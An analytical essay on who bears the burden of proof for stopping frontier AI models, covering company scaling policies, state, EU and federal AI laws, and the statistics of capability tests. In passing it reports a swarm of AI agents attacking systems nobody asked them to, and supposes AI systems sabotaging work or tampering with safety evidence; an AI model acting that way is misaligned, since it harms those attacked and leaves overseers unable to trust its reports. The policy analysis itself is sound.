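Meta's rule requires the most proof from anyone who wants a model stopped. Meta would halt development only if the model would uniquely enable a catastrophe, a condition that fails once a rival's model can do the same thing. xAI's rule is the easiest to check, since anyone with the questions can count how many the model answers. But it measures how often the model refuses, and a low count of answers is weak evidence of what someone could extract with a cleverer prompt.

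OpenAI has repeatedly restricted models without proof that they had reached a dangerous capability threshold. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can operate a computer for its user, as High in biology and chemistry. It called the decision precautionary because it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It classified GPT-5 the same way that August. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that it had reached the threshold. OpenAI still released all three models, with extra monitoring and more blocked requests. Its management made these decisions, so outsiders can't tell how much doubt would be enough next time.

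### Anthropic's rule of 2025

Anthropic went further and wrote a rule about doubt into its policy. The first version, from September 2023, tied safeguards to tests specified in advance. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research institute GovAI, the company also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level.

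In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the fixed tests with a requirement to argue affirmatively that a model was far enough below each threshold. It did so because fixed tests could miss new risks or trigger too early, and because the best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. The change also moved the burden of proof. Previously, a model that triggered none of the tests could keep its lighter safeguards, but now someone inside the company had to make the case for them.

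That case had four parts in version 2.2, which was in force when Claude Opus 4 came out. Anthropic had to show that it had mapped the most likely and most serious routes to harm. It needed strong evidence from tests that the model lacked the necessary skills. It had to show that researchers with an attacker's resources could not draw those skills out of a version of the model without safety training. Finally, it had to forecast informally whether further training or better techniques would change the results before the next round of tests.

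If any of this failed, Anthropic would treat the model as having crossed the threshold. According to a footnote, there might be "a substantial period" when models were not demonstrably close to a threshold but the company still could not rule the risk out. Anthropic was in this position in May 2025, when it applied its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4. These included tighter security for the model's weights, as well as programs called classifiers that scan users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material about weapons.

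If the protections were not ready, version 2.2 allowed Anthropic to use temporary measures that gave the same assurance. Failing that, it would replace the model with a weaker one, or delete the weights if it could not secure them. It would pause the training of any model at least as capable until it met the security standard. Anthropic thought it would rarely need the harsher steps.

The rule was strict about doubt, but Anthropic still decided what the safeguards had to achieve. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the release of Claude Opus 4. Its only change narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, so that safeguards no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the weights. Anthropic argued that the biological threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to result from a universal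 method of bypassing the safeguards than from theft. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic still lowered one of its requirements just before it had to meet it.

### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

By early 2026 the rule was becoming harder to satisfy. One threshold in version 2.2 was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but added that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and needed more subjective assessments than it would like. If a model did cross the threshold, Anthropic had to make an affirmative case that identified the main risks from the model pursuing its own goals and explained how Anthropic had reduced them to an acceptable level. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 even though it had judged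 the model to be below the threshold, so as not to depend entirely on that judgement.

Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0, giving three reasons. The first was the zone of ambiguity, meaning that in some cases it could not tell whether its models had crossed a threshold. Anthropic had hoped that crossing one would give it evidence to persuade governments and rivals to act too. Doubt was enough for Anthropic to restrict its own model, but it made "a weak external case" for restricting anyone else's.

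The political climate had also turned against regulation, and a single company might be unable to achieve the protections needed at higher capability levels. Anthropic cited a report in which RAND, a research organisation, had concluded that defending model weights against the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Version 2.2 dealt with the zone of ambiguity by requiring safeguards in cases of doubt, and Anthropic reports that the ASL-3 protections proved feasible at reasonable cost. The ambiguity alone therefore did not require a weaker rule. The rule became a problem when it called for protections the company might not be able to build. Doubt about whether a model had crossed a higher threshold could then have stopped Anthropic from training new models for as long as the doubt lasted. Anthropic could have defined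 the higher levels of protection loosely enough to meet them easily, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

Version 3.0 dropped the general commitment to pause and the commitment to make an affirmative case at the automated-research threshold. It moved the equivalent argument into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal post, *responsible scaling policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. So the old promise was weaker than many readers had assumed. But while it stood, anyone at Anthropic who wanted to go ahead without the safeguards would have had to change the policy publicly first.

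### The collective-action defence

Anthropic's main argument for no longer binding itself is that the risk to society depends on what every developer does. If one company paused while others carried on without strong protections, Anthropic argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the others. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

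This argument is serious because a pause that merely hands the lead to a careless rival could leave everyone worse off. But it depends on whether the company's continued work slows the race or speeds it up. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a careful company can start a "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy its safety practices to compete for staff and customers. He says the effect is strongest when the careful company leads, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

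Every company can also make this argument. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI announces the change and judges that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. If each leading company makes its restraint depend on the others', all of them can go ahead, each correctly noting that the rest haven't stopped. Nobody then has to show that the industry's combined risk is acceptable. Anthropic responds that governments or other outside bodies should impose the same duty on all developers.

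### What counts as a "strong argument"?

Anthropic recommends that any developer whose model crosses a threshold make a "strong argument" that catastrophic risk is contained. It used to prescribe lists of controls for future models, but found them too rigid. Version 3.4 of its policy pairs each recommendation with what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors' actions.

| Threshold | What every frontier developer should argue | What Anthropic plans for itself |
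|---|---|---|
| Significant help for people with basic technical training in making known types of chemical or biological weapon | Individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3; expects to meet the recommendation but gives no guarantee |
| Replacing the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of these kinds | The same for well-resourced teams, which probably requires much stronger security | Extend ASL-3 protections to more uses; advise governments on the most worrying threats |
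| AI systems trusted and capable enough that catastrophic sabotage is plausible | The systems will not carry out such sabotage | Report on the systems' abilities, behaviour and monitoring; expects to meet the recommendation but gives no guarantee |
| Automating or dramatically accelerating AI research | Neither users, thieves, hostile states nor the company's own staff will become significantly more able to cause a catastrophe, and the models are unlikely to cause one themselves | Security research, full records of AI development, and tests of its models' behaviour; gives no guarantee of how safe such models will be |

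The recommendations put the burden of proof on the developer. At the last threshold, the developer's argument has to cover misuse by the company's own chief executive. It also has to allow for the possibility that AI systems, which may by then be doing much of the safety analysis, have tampered with the evidence.

But Anthropic does not define "strong". It admits that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and says outside bodies should ultimately judge the arguments. Until they do, each company decides whether its own argument is strong enough.

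Anthropic commits to the recommendations only in narrow circumstances, all involving a "highly capable" model, its term for one that has crossed the automated-research threshold. If Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it promises to delay development and deployment until it can make the strong argument. The promise ends once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If instead it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make strong arguments, it promises to match or exceed their overall protection, and to delay until it does.

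Suppose three companies are about to reach the threshold. Anthropic and one rival have excellent safeguards, and the other rival has poor ones. Anthropic has no significant lead, so the first promise does not apply. The second does not apply either, because the rival with poor safeguards cannot make a strong argument. Anthropic may still choose to wait, but its policy does not require it to.

In 2025, under version 2.2, Anthropic had to hold back if it could not show that its own model was safe enough. Under these promises, it has to hold back only if it has clear or strong evidence about other companies, so uncertainty alone no longer restricts it. Anthropic expects that it often "will not have enough information" to know whether the promises apply, and would then use its best judgement. A separate promise covers cases where a rival adopts a much better safeguard at a cost Anthropic could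 match, but it commits Anthropic only to a significant effort and not to any delay.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make the "ultimate determination" about whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. If the case for proceeding depends largely on the claim that Anthropic's models add little to the risk others already impose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve. The trust has no financial stake in the company and helps choose its directors. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the trust.

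Anthropic now relies heavily on public disclosure in place of its old commitments. In every risk report, it must discuss whether it has crossed a threshold, whether it is meeting its own recommendations for the whole industry, and why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. It must acknowledge a high absolute risk even when its own contribution is small. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out eight numbered claims in its section on misaligned models and lists the limitations separately. Readers can at least see which claim they would reject, which they couldn't do if Anthropic announced only that a model had passed its tests.

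### Crossing the automated-research threshold

The automated-research threshold matters most because the binding promises depend on it. Anthropic considers this threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI has dramatically accelerated AI progress. The second condition requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" twice the normal rate of progress, and automation must plausibly account for much of the increase.

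The policy gives an example of doubling the rate of progress. If in a normal year developers use three times as much computation and make their methods three times as efficient, the overall gain is ninefold. Doubling the rate would fit two years of progress into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times.

In July 2026 Anthropic made clear that a steady or slowing pace of progress would not count, however much of it was due to AI. Suppose human researchers had run short of ideas and could manage only a threefold gain alone, but AI tools kept the gain at ninefold. The tools would have doubled the rate of progress, since a ninefold gain is two threefold gains in succession, yet the threshold would not be crossed. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace may well stay steady. The change makes the threshold fit that purpose better,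 but it also means that AI could be doing half the work of advancing AI without the company having to declare anything.

The evidence soon came very close to the threshold. In its August report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the unredacted report, and that most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed. A plausible crossing would have been enough to trigger safeguards under a rule like that of version 2.2, but version 3.4 requires Anthropic to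 determine that the crossing has happened or is to be expected.

Anthropic has reasons not to make that determination. Doing so makes the competitor promises apply, can make outside review compulsory, and publicly signals that the company may be approaching a danger it has warned about for years. No outsider can make the determination instead. If only the company can declare a threshold crossed, and doing so has drawbacks for it, it has a motive to judge borderline evidence insufficient.

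Yet in November Anthropic did declare that the threshold was met. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Zinner compares three versions of its prospectus. On 26 October it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November it disclosed that it had determined the threshold was met, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, in its report on Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had concluded with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold.

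The determination is evidence against the suspicion that Anthropic would never admit to crossing a threshold. But Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages. Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, so securities law may have given Anthropic a stronger reason to disclose than its safety policy did. Acting on a forecast is sensible here, because by the time faster progress shows up in benchmarks, the research behind it is finished. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications. Because the determination rests on future models, it is not obvious that any existing model counts as "highly capable". The promise that applies to a company in the lead would still require clear evidence that no rival was close behind.

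### Restrictions that no threshold required

Anthropic's most severe restriction of a finished model came from outside this system. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview and declined to release it to the public. The model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to a limited group of technology companies and organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. It said its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required the decision. The policy's thresholds cover weapons, sabotage and automated research, but not cyberattacks, and Version 2.2 had listed cyber operations only as a capability to keep assessing.

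Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with more protection in 2025, when it had a rule to apply but no clear evidence that the model was dangerous. In 2026 it withheld Mythos Preview from the public, although no rule applied. The evidence of danger was unusually direct in that case, since a programmer can check whether a reported flaw is real. A threshold for cyberattacks might have produced the same result, but a company less worried about cyberattacks could have released such a model without breaking a policy like Anthropic's.

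On 30 November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had again used its discretion, delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as intended. No security incident or credible fear of one had prompted the delay. After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Amodei suggested a legal minimum of perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models.

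Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors did not seem to mind. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened. Critics wanted much more. Days before the company's shares began trading on 19 November, a coalition organised by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory. On the day trading began, more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters called for a ban on using AI to build more capable AI.

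Amodei still considers a general halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable". He says he believes AI can be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". That leaves the burden of proof with whoever thinks Anthropic should stop, and Anthropic would judge whether they had met it.

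## What do AI laws require developers or governments to prove?

Anthropic can judge its own models because no American law gives that decision to anyone else. California came close to changing this in 2024, when its legislature passed Senate Bill 1047. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. An early version exempted developers from most of the bill's duties only if they could "reasonably exclude" the possibility that a model had a hazardous capability, so doubt would have counted against the developer.

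The version that passed was milder. Before releasing a model, a developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage. The developer could not have released a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of such harm. But developers would not have needed permission to release a model, and the state's Attorney General would have had to prove a violation in court. The main penalties would have applied only if the violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat.

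Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He wrote that California could not "wait for a major catastrophe", but he would not accept a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He also rightly objected that the bill ignored smaller, specialised models, which might prove just as dangerous. His demand for empirical analysis was harder to satisfy than this objection, because developers held most of the evidence, some of which the bill would have made them produce.

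Later laws have required more evidence from developers, but none of those below makes them wait for a government's approval.

| Law | What the developer must show | To whom | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | That it has published a safety framework and follows it | The public and state officials | It may release the model |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same | The public and a state oversight office | It may release the model |
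| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | That it has assessed the model's systemic risks and reduced them to an acceptable level | The European Commission's AI Office | It decides whether the risk is acceptable; the Commission can intervene |
| US federal law | No general duty to show safety before release | Nobody | It may release the model |

### Disclosure in California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish and follow a frontier safety framework, and report on each new model by the time they release it. The report summarises their assessment of catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.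 They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

The law sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be. Each developer chooses its own thresholds, so a developer with a lax threshold complies if it applies that threshold and describes it truthfully. A developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The Attorney General must prove any breach in court, and the maximum penalty of $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company with these duties.

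In *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) observe that new legislation increasingly uses these frameworks to hold companies to account, and ask what the frameworks commit each company to do. Under SB 53, a vague framework leaves the state with little to enforce. The law still improves on a voluntary policy because it can penalize a company for misleading statements about its risks, and it protects employees who report serious dangers.

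New York's legislature went further in June 2025, passing a version of the RAISE Act that forbade developers to deploy a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban and brought the act close to California's law. The amended duties begin on 1 January 2027. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee developers, who will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

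### The European presumption

The European Union's AI Act places stricter duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning that their capabilities are advanced enough to cause serious harm across the EU. It presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. A common estimate of training compute is

C = 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters (the learned numbers in the model) and D the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the line. One with 70 billion parameters and the same data takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴. It escapes the presumption, although the Commission can still designate it as a systemic risk on other grounds.

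The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It can try to rebut the presumption with "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that, exceptionally, the model's specific characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the arguments inadequate, the model keeps its classification. The developer therefore bears the burden of proof. If doubt remains, it must meet the stricter duties, but it does not lose the right to release the model.

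Those duties are to test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. Developers can demonstrate compliance by following the voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Signatories promise to go ahead with a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable, after allowing a safety margin. Before release, they must normally give the AI Office a report that justifies this decision and describes the conditions under which it would no longer hold. They must also have independent outside evaluators assess the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a qualified evaluator.

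Of the regimes in the table, this one comes closest to requiring a developer to show safety before release. But the developer itself decides whether it has done so, and the AI Office does not have to approve the report. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can require further safeguards if its evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, and can tell a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. By the time the Commission uses these powers, the burden has moved to it and the model may already be in use.

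### What Washington can require

The US government briefly required some evidence from developers. In October 2023, President Biden used the Defense Production Act to make them report safety tests on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. That June, the Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for national-security risks under voluntary agreements with developers. The center was not set up as a regulator, and these agreements give it no power to stop a release.

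An executive order in 2026 gave the government a larger role. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, June 2026) welcomed the order as an incremental step and asked for more. On 29 September six AI companies signed an accord with Trump on what the White House calls "super intelligence". It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, but *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it is voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

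Congress has dozens of AI bills before it, according to Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. They differ widely in who would have to prove what:

- A bipartisan House draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would write existing federal programmes into law and override state AI laws for three years, as Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, reports. A safety group told Roll Call, for *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), that it does too little about the dangers of advanced AI.
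- A bill from Representative Ro Khanna would make it a crime to build AI that improves itself before the federal government has put safeguards in place, according to Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*. Developers would have to wait even if nobody had shown that their systems were dangerous.
- Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would ban superintelligence permanently and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. No proof of safety could lift a permanent ban.

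Under another federal draft, a government evaluator would examine a model but could not block its release. An unfavourable result would have no direct legal effect, although it might embarrass the company or prompt other officials to act. If the evaluator missed a deadline, the developer could release the model just as it could after a favourable report. This is a serious weakness because laboratory trials are slow, and a short deadline could expire before the most informative results arrived.

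A deadline does protect developers from an agency that blocks a product by never deciding. Under a 1938 American statute, a company could sell a new drug after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration objected. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the agency, kept thalidomide off the market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. She had the power to refuse, which the evaluator in the AI draft lacks. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere, and in 1962 Congress required the agency to approve a new drug before a company could sell it.

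Whether any of these bills becomes law depends partly on the White House. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, but in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) notes that a bill would have to survive the veto of a president who prefers light regulation. He sees an opportunity for narrow rules that address the main concerns without holding back innovation. In *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here's the Mistake to Avoid*, Arnold and Amdur (2026) argue that Congress, not the states, must act decisively because AI is central to national security and foreign relations. But if Congress overrides state laws without replacing them, even the duty to disclose could disappear.

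### Amodei's move from disclosure to control

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had mixed feelings about SB 1047. In the June essay, he explains that the company expected AI to become capable of helping with biological weapons or of acting dangerously on its own, but did not know exactly how these risks would appear or how best to test for them. A law written too early might impose useless requirements and miss the real dangers. Anthropic had seen this problem in its own policy, where following a rigid list could mean spending 95% of its compliance effort on things that hardly mattered.

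Anthropic therefore supported disclosure laws, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois. Amodei expected disclosure to produce evidence that lawmakers could use to write more precise rules. By June 2026 he thought lawmakers had enough evidence: "now the risks are clearly here". His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the public because of its ability to find security flaws. He wanted independent tests of the most capable models for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

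The framework that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would have to engage an evaluator with no financial interest in them, and give it their unredacted risk reports and access to their most capable models.

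Amodei compared the plan to aviation regulation, but the framework is weaker than that. An aircraft manufacturer has to show that a new design meets the rules before the regulator will certify it. Anthropic's framework does not require a certificate before each release. In its main option for enforcement, an agency could seek fines or a ban on further releases in four situations:

- the developer did not publish the required reports or evaluations;
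- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- the developer's assessment or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with safeguards.

A developer that withholds evidence would therefore lose. But if a qualified evaluator has all the time and access it needs and still cannot tell whether a model is dangerous, none of the four conditions applies, so the model stays on the market.

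Anthropic also offers lawmakers options for limiting the agency, which they can combine. One would require the agency to go to court for any remedy, where it would normally have to prove its case. Another would forbid it to act on its own assessment of risk, so it could not stop a model that its scientists thought dangerous if the outside evaluator disagreed. These limits have a legitimate purpose, since an official with broad discretion could punish a company for political reasons.

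Three months later, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for wanting to slow AI development itself. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was small, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet.

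On 30 November Amodei outlined legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier. The speed limit is the legal wait of 60 to 90 days that he suggested when he announced Anthropic's 14-day trial. *AI*, a newsletter article by Parekh (2026), describes two larger changes. Developers would have to assess a frontier model when they began training it or using it internally, not just before release. The government could also stop a training run. To pace the frontier, Amodei now preferred capability thresholds to a cap on computing power. A qualified agency would block models that reached a threshold without matching safety and security measures.

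Parekh calls the combination "something close to a license to train", because an agency could stop a model even without an imminent risk. That could put the burden on developers to show that their safeguards match the model's capabilities. But Congress would still have to decide what happens when tests cannot show whether a model has reached a threshold.

Amodei also wants to keep companies liable for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they complied with AI laws. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and supports Amodei's view that federal law should set a minimum that states can exceed. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, but it usually leaves the burden with the injured person, who must prove fault after the harm.

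### Did Amodei wait for demonstrated danger?

Amodei had long thought severe risks likely, yet he asked for binding controls only after Mythos Preview had clearly shown one of them. He writes that regulators' early steps are at least a year behind AI's progress. His own proposals may have contributed to the delay by starting with disclosure. In June he also argued against planning for dangers that had not yet emerged, saying "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves," but within six months he was asking for a power to stop training runs.

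But he did not wait for a catastrophe. Mythos Preview had demonstrated a dangerous ability, and the swarm's attacks had done little damage. In September he used those attacks to reason about what more capable agents might do, much as the *Ethyl* court let regulators act on a risk before anyone had proved harm. His June proposal also covered biological weapons, though he wrote only that those risks "may soon follow".

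His stated reason for waiting was that nobody yet knew which rules would work, not that he doubted the danger. He applies the same reasoning to calls for a pause in 2023, which he says "made little sense" because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling later ones. This is a reasonable argument against detailed technical requirements. It is less persuasive against giving an agency a general power to intervene, since the agency could have worked out the tests as models improved. In 2024, though, officials would have had little evidence and might have used such a power badly.

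### Regulatory capture and other objections

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council on science and technology, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competitors. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that audits and evaluators are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". He said the plan would not work at all for the many small, customised models that businesses use.

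A fixed compliance cost does burden smaller companies more. A cost of $20 million a year is 0.1% of revenue for a company earning $20 billion but 20% for one earning $100 million. The June framework largely avoids this problem because its revenue and spending limits exempt small developers. A fast-growing rival would still face the full cost once it reached those limits, and established companies could help write standards that suit their own methods. Exempting small developers also carries a safety risk. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about small models too, especially ones that anyone can download and modify.

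Sacks also doubts the companies' sincerity. In September he presented alarm about AI as a political ploy and suggested that an Anthropic researcher's resignation had been "orchestrated", according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026). A commercial motive is plausible, but the danger could still be real. The plan would let the government stop Anthropic's own models, which is an unusual request from a company that only wants to exclude rivals.

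In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but objects to his proposal for almost the opposite reason to Sacks. Karpf thinks companies should not police themselves, and points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when it proposed to slow down. Amodei's plan for legislation partly answers this objection, since an outside agency would have the final say. The objection applies more strongly to OpenAI's proposal of the same day. OpenAI's leaders wanted companies to prove their safeguards before crossing each new capability limit, but Parekh notes that they named no government role or means of enforcement.

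### Requests and orders in the cryptography case

A few days later, discoveries by two AI companies showed how much the government still depended on their cooperation. While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems in current use, as PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026) reports. The agency urged a faster move to newer encryption standards, which the weaknesses do not affect.

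The companies confirmed the findings on 5 December and said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public. They promised to finish moving their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027. They also restricted access to their cryptographic research (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*). After reports that the NSA had asked AI companies to pause such research, the agency denied that it was slowing AI down (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

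Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said AI companies must act responsibly "as they committed in the historic White House Accord", according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). That accord is voluntary, so Clayton was asking the companies to keep a promise, not citing a legal duty.

It is much less clear what the government could have compelled. California requires developers to report incidents such as the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control that injures someone. A mathematical discovery during a test does not obviously qualify, and the definition in Anthropic's June framework is similar. Federal patent law lets the government order an inventor to keep an invention secret, but only if the inventor applies for a patent. In 1978 the NSA had such an order imposed on George Davida, a computer scientist who had designed an encryption device,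 and the government withdrew it after academics protested. The government might be able to use the Defense Production Act to demand information, as it did under Biden, but using it to stop mathematical research would invite a court challenge.

Cooperation worked in this case because both companies chose to report what they found. A company that kept such a discovery quiet might have broken no law. The companies also noted that "American labs are not the only research labs", and a foreign laboratory that found the same weaknesses would have no duty to tell the US government.

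## Can tests show that a model lacks a dangerous capability?

Tests can show that a model has a dangerous capability more easily than they can show that it lacks one. A model that breaks into a well-defended test network even once has the ability to do so. A failure may mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the testers prompted it badly, allowed too few attempts or set an unrealistic task. Test results are therefore much more useful to someone who has to prove that a model is dangerous than to someone who has to prove that it isn't.

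### What 60 failures prove

Suppose testers let a model attempt an attack 60 times, each attempt independent of the others, and it fails every time. Its true success rate could still be well above zero. If the chance of success on each attempt is p, the chance of 60 straight failures is

(1 − p)⁶⁰

When p is 5%, this comes to about 4.6%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than about 5%, but a rate of 3% or 4% would also fit their results quite well. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit after n straight failures is 3/n, so a limit of one in a thousand would require about 3,000 straight failures. The Surgeon General's committee had a similar problem in 1926, when it found no recognisable poisoning among 57 garage workers.

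An attacker who has a 5% chance of success on each attempt and can try 100 times has a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. Repeated attempts matter most for cyberattacks, where a failure may cost a few dollars. In a laboratory, a failure can use up weeks of work and scarce materials.

The 5% limit also applies only to the conditions of the test. If a faulty tool spoiled all 60 attempts, the attempts were hardly independent, and the testers learned little more than they would have from one. A skilled user, or someone who later connects the same model to better software, might succeed far more often than the testers did. Repeating the same test does not remove this uncertainty, but developers can allow for it by making cautious assumptions. OpenAI, for example, counts a model's refusals in biology tests as successes when it calculates an upper limit on the model's ability.

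Sometimes a model does too well on a test for the result to show what it cannot do. In June, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly set an upper limit on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model tested by METR had solved before, and METR could not set a limit from the tasks alone. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, drawing on the trend in earlier models, some information from Anthropic and the model's mistakes, such as poor choices about which measures of success to pursue.

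### Three trials of AI help with biology

Uplift trials compare people who have a model with people who have only ordinary tools. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic ran one in which participants planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested novices in a physical laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) covers biology problems that novices could solve at a computer.

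| Trial | Participants | Comparison | Result with AI and without | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
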